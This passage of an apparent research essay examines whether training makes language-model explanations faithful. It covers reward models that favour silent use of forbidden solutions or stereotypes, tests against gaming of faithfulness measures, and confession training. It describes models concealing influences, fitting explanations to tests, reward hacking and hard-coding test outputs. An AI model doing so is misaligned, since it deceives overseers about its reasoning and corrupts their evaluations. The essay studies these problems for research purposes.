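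They illustrate this with an AI that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. The developers see the same reports but have no record of sunshine. One agent gives its own best guess about whether the sun was shining, while another gives the answer the developers would judge to be true from the reports. As long as those judgements are correct during training, both agents earn the same reward. Their answers can differ later, for instance if a broken instrument misleads the developers and the first agent knows about it.

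According to the theorem, no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour can be certain to produce an honest agent, even when all the feedback is correct. The argument is that such a strategy provides no basis for selecting between agents that are equally capable by its own standard, so it may produce the one that imitates the evaluation.

The theorem rules out certainty, but it doesn't give a probability that training will go wrong. Friedl and colleagues identify conditions under which correct feedback gives an agent an incentive to answer honestly. The theorem also doesn't cover strategies that examine the agent's internals, though such a strategy would need a measurement that reliably separates honest agents from imitators. Reconstructing activations from a description doesn't provide one, because a false description can carry enough information for a good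 reconstruction.

Questions about a model's own answers are easier than questions about the vault in one respect. A developer can rerun a model without the metadata tag to see whether it still answers "open", but nobody can rerun history to see whether the diamond was really there. In Friedl and colleagues' terms, developers can observe the effect of a known cue, though this requires another run. The effect becomes latent when nobody suspects that the tag matters, or when the question is how the tag led to the answer, which a rerun can't show.

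## Does the training improve faithfulness or only the measured score?

Suppose the metadata tag in the circuit example changed the model's answer, but the model's explanation cited unobstructed paths. After training, the model still follows the tag but now writes "I went by the tag". If the model reaches its answer the same way as before, the training has made the explanation faithful by changing only the explanation. Someone who wants to understand an existing model would prefer this outcome, because training that changes the answers produces explanations of a different model.

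Training may produce explanations fitted to the test. A model might write "I went by the tag" because the test rewarded that sentence whenever the answer and the tag agreed. The sentence would then be true in some cases and false in others, and human readers couldn't tell which from its wording. When Admoni and colleagues had three people rate 80 explanations for plausibility, the original models averaged 2.92 out of 3 and the trained models 2.88. The study was meant only to check that training hadn't spoiled the explanations as prose, and it doesn't show whether they are faithful.

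### Reward models that read only the text

Training can fit explanations to a score even when developers don't set out to train the explanations. Developers often grade responses with a reward model, a separate network that predicts which responses people would prefer. In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) used two settings to study what happens when a prompt contains useful information that the model has been told to ignore.

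- In Math Book, the model answers a multiple-choice algebra problem. The prompt includes a "math book" that contains the solution to that very problem, and an instruction not to use the solutions.
- In BiasQA, the model picks a male or female pronoun to complete a sentence about, for example, a client and a toolmaker. The prompt tells it not to rely on stereotypes about professions.

To test whether the forbidden information matters, the researchers replace the solution with one for an unrelated problem, or the profession with a neutral word such as "person", and run the model again. Llama-3.1-8B used the solutions even before further training. Its accuracy was 18.1 percentage points higher with the matching solution in the prompt than with an unrelated one, but the share of responses that acknowledged using the solutions differed by only 1.6 points.

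The reward models gave the model no incentive to be more open. Among correct answers, responses that admitted using the solutions scored lower than responses that didn't, because an admission shows that the model broke an instruction, while a violation the response doesn't mention looks the same as honest work.

Ferreira and colleagues first had a reward model with 27 billion parameters pick the best of 16 responses. In Math Book, accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6% and acknowledgments fell from 2.7% to 1.7%, which they read as a sign of growing deception. But much of the rise in accuracy can be explained without deception, because a good reward model also picks out correct answers when the solution is missing. The gap between accuracy with the solution and accuracy without it narrowed from 18.8 points to 15.0. BiasQA is better evidence of growing deception. The share of stereotypical answers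 rose from 56.7% to 72.4%, and the gap to the neutral version widened from 7.6 points to 20.9, while acknowledgments rose by only 7 points.

They add the missing fact to the reward model's input. If removing the solution and rerunning the model changes the answer, they append this sentence to the original response: "I acknowledge that I used the SOLUTIONS part of the MATH BOOK." The reward model needs no retraining. A stricter rule adds the sentence only if the original answer was correct and the rerun's was not (or, in BiasQA, if the original answer was stereotypical and the rerun's was not). The looser rule needs no answer key, but it also adds the sentence when the original answer was wrong, even though a model that had copied the solution would have been right.

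When the reward model only chose among 16 responses, the stricter rule closed 41% of the Math Book gap between results with and without the forbidden information, and 71% of the BiasQA gap. The looser rule seems to have closed 9% and 32%, though the paper labels both pairs of figures with the stricter rule's name.

They also trained the model with DPO, on pairs of the best and worst of ten responses. The table shows the percentage of unfaithful explanations with the 27-billion-parameter reward model. An explanation counts as unfaithful if it doesn't acknowledge the forbidden information, the answer is the one the information favours, and the rerun gives a different answer.

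| Setting | Answer scored | Before DPO | Ordinary reward | Added sentence, looser rule | Added sentence, stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math Book | Single response | 24.8 | 27.2 | 28.3 | 23.6 |
| Math Book | Majority of 16 | 27.2 | 33.9 | 35.2 | 32.5 |
| BiasQA | Single response | 13.7 | 20.8 | 10.7 | 12.3 |
| BiasQA | Majority of 16 | 14.1 | 25.0 | 7.5 | 11.7 |

The added sentence lowered the share of unfaithful explanations in 14 of 16 comparisons with the ordinary reward, counting those that used a second, smaller reward model. It helped much less in Math Book than in BiasQA. With majority voting in Math Book, every version of DPO left more unfaithful explanations than before training, even with the added sentence. The effect of ordinary DPO also depends on the reward model. With the smaller one, it reduced unfaithful explanations in BiasQA from 14.1% to 9.8% under majority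 voting.

The researchers attach the added sentence whether or not the response already admits to using the solutions, so candid and silent responses look equally guilty of using them. This removes the advantage of silence without rewarding candour, so the model's main incentive is to stop using the forbidden information. It did so to some extent. In BiasQA, the gap between results with and without the profession was about 7 to 8 points smaller than with ordinary DPO. Acknowledgments usually became more common too, so some of the improvement was in the explanations and some came from reasoning that had changed to fit them. The change in reasoning is welcome here because the prompt had forbidden the stereotypes, but it would be less welcome in a tool for explaining an existing model.

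The percentages in the table rely on the same rerun that decides when to add the sentence, so they don't test the remedy independently. The researchers did avoid a common weakness by keeping the judge model that detects acknowledgments in the evaluation out of training, so the trained model could not learn the judge's mistakes.

### Faithfulness bias

Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, call this problem faithfulness bias, meaning that a reward model favours plausible-sounding explanations over faithful ones. They consider it harder to fix than other known biases, such as a preference for long responses. Developers can correct for length because it is easy to measure. But a faithful explanation and a fabricated one may have exactly the same wording, in which case a reward model that receives only the response cannot distinguish them.

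This limits a standard defence against reward hacking, combining the scores of several reward models. Pan and colleagues report that such ensembles still fail when their members make similar errors. Reward models that read only the text are all missing the same information, so adding more of them shouldn't help much.

Their survey suggests that faithfulness depends partly on which part of the response is rewarded. They cite Chua and Evans (2025) for evidence that training against reward models that score the whole chain of thought favours unfaithful responses. Rewarding only the final answer avoids that pressure, but it doesn't make models forthcoming. According to the survey, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) found that when such training led a model to exploit a misleading signal more often, the model did not become more likely to mention it.

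Pan and colleagues conclude that no current approach reliably improves faithfulness under comprehensive measures. Their survey's literature search ended in April 2025, before most of the training methods discussed here appeared, so the conclusion needs updating. They also attribute faithfulness bias to a fundamental limitation of reward models, which I think is only partly right. A reward model can't infer from the response alone what drove the answer, but a developer can measure this and give the reward model that information, as Ferreira and colleagues did. The information comes from comparing two answers, not from the model's internal states as Pan and colleagues describe, so anyone who can edit the prompt and rerun the model can supply it.

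Penalising the content of a model's chain of thought can also teach the model to hide a behaviour without giving it up.

### Checks for explanations fitted to the test

A better score has several possible causes other than a better explanation, and different checks rule out different ones.

Training may have changed the model's answers to fit its explanations. To test for this, a researcher can freeze the original model and have the trained model explain the original's answers. Admoni and colleagues ran this test directly and got mixed results. Guo and colleagues effectively ran it too when they compared the trained model's explanations with the original model's labels. The explanations matched most of those labels, but they matched the trained model's own labels more often.

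It is unclear whether the training in Cheah and colleagues' study improved faithfulness or only the measured score, because their paper is inconsistent about whose decisions the evaluation used. If it used the trained model's decisions, part of the gain may come from those decisions drifting towards the old labels. They acknowledge this possibility but did not measure the drift.

Freezing the answering model is the wrong way to test methods meant to change how the model answers. For example, *Causal Consistency Regularization* (2025) describes Counterfactual Sensitivity Regularization as aiming to make written reasoning "a necessary component" of reaching the answer.

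*The answer alone may reveal the influence.* A simulator that sees only the answer measures how much an observer could predict without the explanation. Hase and Potts trained gpt-oss-120b on science questions with cues and measured how well a simulator could tell when a cue had mattered. Training raised the score from 0.613 to 0.837 when the simulator saw the chain of thought, and from 0.570 to 0.572 when it didn't. The chain of thought added about 0.04 before training and more than 0.26 afterwards. Without the answer-only scores, the original chains of thought would have looked much more informative than they were.

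The gain may also be specific to one measure of faithfulness. A second measure of a different kind can test for this, preferably one that isn't computed from the same data. Gains under LIME did not carry over to integrated gradients. The training methods that Jia and colleagues propose are less exposed to this problem because their reward doesn't include any measure of faithfulness, so the model hasn't been rewarded for scoring well on one. In their mathematics experiment, training with CoT Gradient made the answer depend more on the reasoning and less on the prompt, according to the gradient measures. This was also true when they looked only at responses that followed a hint. Cheah and colleagues found a similar but weaker effect. Models that had learned to mention influences also became modestly better at answering "Yes" or "No" when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision,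 although both tasks used the same influence labels.

Failing this check doesn't prove gaming, because two good measures can disagree. Zaman and Srivastava point out that a chain of thought can omit the cue and still contain enough detail for an observer to reproduce the model's prediction, so it would pass one test and fail the other. After a failure, though, the developer can claim improvement only on the measure used in training.

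A model may have learned a habit that works only for familiar influences, such as mentioning a teacher whenever the prompt includes one. Testing on types of prompt change that were not in the training data exposes this, if the new type is different enough. A new authority figure who recommends an answer is a fairly easy test. A comment that warns against an answer is harder, and an inserted adverb is harder still for a model trained only on opinions.

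A model may score better by naming every cue, including those that did not influence its answer. Counting these false admissions helps guard against this, both when comparing models and when comparing one model before and after training. Among the trained Qwen3 models that Hase and Potts tested on unseen cues, the 30-billion-parameter model named influential cues more often than the 235-billion-parameter one, but it also named more cues that had made no difference. A ranking based only on how often the models named influential cues would have favoured the smaller model. The accuracy of the count depends on how admissions are detected. Cheah and colleagues look for grammatical forms of the inserted word, which can miss paraphrases, so they may undercount both true and false admissions.

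An explanation can score higher by being longer, which gives it more chances to include what the test looks for, or by being shorter, which gives it fewer chances to include something false. Cheah and colleagues found that training shortened explanations most when they didn't mention the insertion. They call this a "risk-averse" strategy and warn that it may leave out context a human overseer would need. Omitting that context doesn't necessarily lower the reward.

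Finally, activation patching can test whether the answer and the explanation share computation. It is the only check here that could distinguish models that behave alike but work differently. Guo and colleagues found a stronger link between answer and explanation in their main model than in one trained without the KL term.

### How the main methods fare

The table applies these checks to six methods: Admoni and colleagues' attribution matching, Cheah and colleagues' mention reward, Hase and Potts's simulator-based training, Akter and colleagues' corrupted-reasoning penalty (CSR), Jia and colleagues' CoT Gradient method, and Guo and colleagues' fixed labels with a KL term. "Not faced" means the experiments described so far include no such test.

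| Method | Frozen answering model | Answer-only simulator | Different kind of measure | Unseen types of change | False admissions | Length | Activation patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution matching | Mixed | Not faced | Failed | Not faced | Doesn't apply | Not faced | Not faced |
| Mention reward | Unclear | Not faced | Small gain | Mostly failed | Passed | Warning sign | Not faced |
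| Simulator-based training | Not faced | Passed with cues | Not faced | Mixed | Passed | Passed with rewriting | Not faced |
| CSR | Doesn't apply | Not faced | Not faced | Passed for similar edits | Doesn't apply | Not faced | Not faced |
| CoT Gradient | Doesn't apply | Not faced | Passed | Passed in one model | Not faced | Not faced | Not faced |
| Fixed labels with a KL term | Passed | Not faced | Not faced | Not faced | Passed | Doesn't apply | Mostly passed |

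The number of passes is a poor way to rank the methods. Attribution matching looks worst partly because Admoni and colleagues ran a demanding test and published the result, whereas several other methods haven't faced a comparable test. CoT Gradient's pass is also stronger evidence than CSR's, because it came from hints that were absent from training, while CSR's came from edits that resemble the training edits.

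Some of the gaps would be easy to fill. The mention reward most needs a comparison with a simulator that sees only the answer, because an outsider might guess that a teacher's opinion influenced the answer just from seeing that the two agree. CoT Gradient lacks a check for the length of the reasoning, and longer reasoning would by itself shift both gradient measures in the direction that counts as an improvement.

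It would help to test whether the model's answer depends on its stated reasoning after simulator-based training. The trained model writes that it will adjust its response to the user's opinion and then does so. A researcher could delete that sentence, or replace it with a statement that the opinion will make no difference, and see whether the answer changes. If it does, the admission has become part of how the model reaches its answer. If it doesn't, the explanation could still be faithful, because the user's opinion may be affecting the answer in some other way that the model is reporting.

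### Rewarding a separate confession

These checks detect gaming after training. OpenAI's confession training, described in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar, Chen and colleagues, 2025), tries to remove one incentive for it. After answering, the model is asked for a confession, a report on how well it complied with its instructions and policies. The reward for the confession depends only on its honesty and doesn't affect the reward for the answer.

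Math Book shows why it matters to score the confession separately from the answer. Suppose a reward model gives 1 point for a correct answer and subtracts 0.5 if the model admits using the solutions. Copying silently earns 1 point and copying openly earns 0.5, so training favours silence. With a separately scored confession, the copied answer earns 1 point whatever the model then confesses. If an honest confession earns another point and a false denial earns nothing, the model scores higher by admitting that it copied.

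Joglekar and colleagues trained GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on situations outside the training data, including hallucination, failures to follow instructions, scheming and reward hacking. When the model lied or left out a shortcoming in its answer, it often admitted this in the confession. Training made the confessions only modestly more honest, so the model probably had much of its tendency to confess before training.

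The method removes the pressure to hide misconduct in order to protect the answer's reward. The incentive for misconduct remains, since a copied answer still earns full reward. The answers may also change, because the same parameters produce the answer and the confession, and training on one can affect the other even when their rewards are separate.

Training also still rewards the model for satisfying whoever grades the confession. Joglekar and colleagues assume that telling the truth is the easiest way to earn the confession reward. This is most plausible for flagrant misbehaviour, such as hard-coding the expected test outputs into a program, because a false denial would be hard to defend. It is less plausible when a metadata tag tipped the model towards "open". A grader who doesn't know about the tag's influence might accept a denial, or even mark down a true confession as unfounded. Giving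 the grader the result of a rerun without the tag would fix that, but only for influences that somebody has thought to test.
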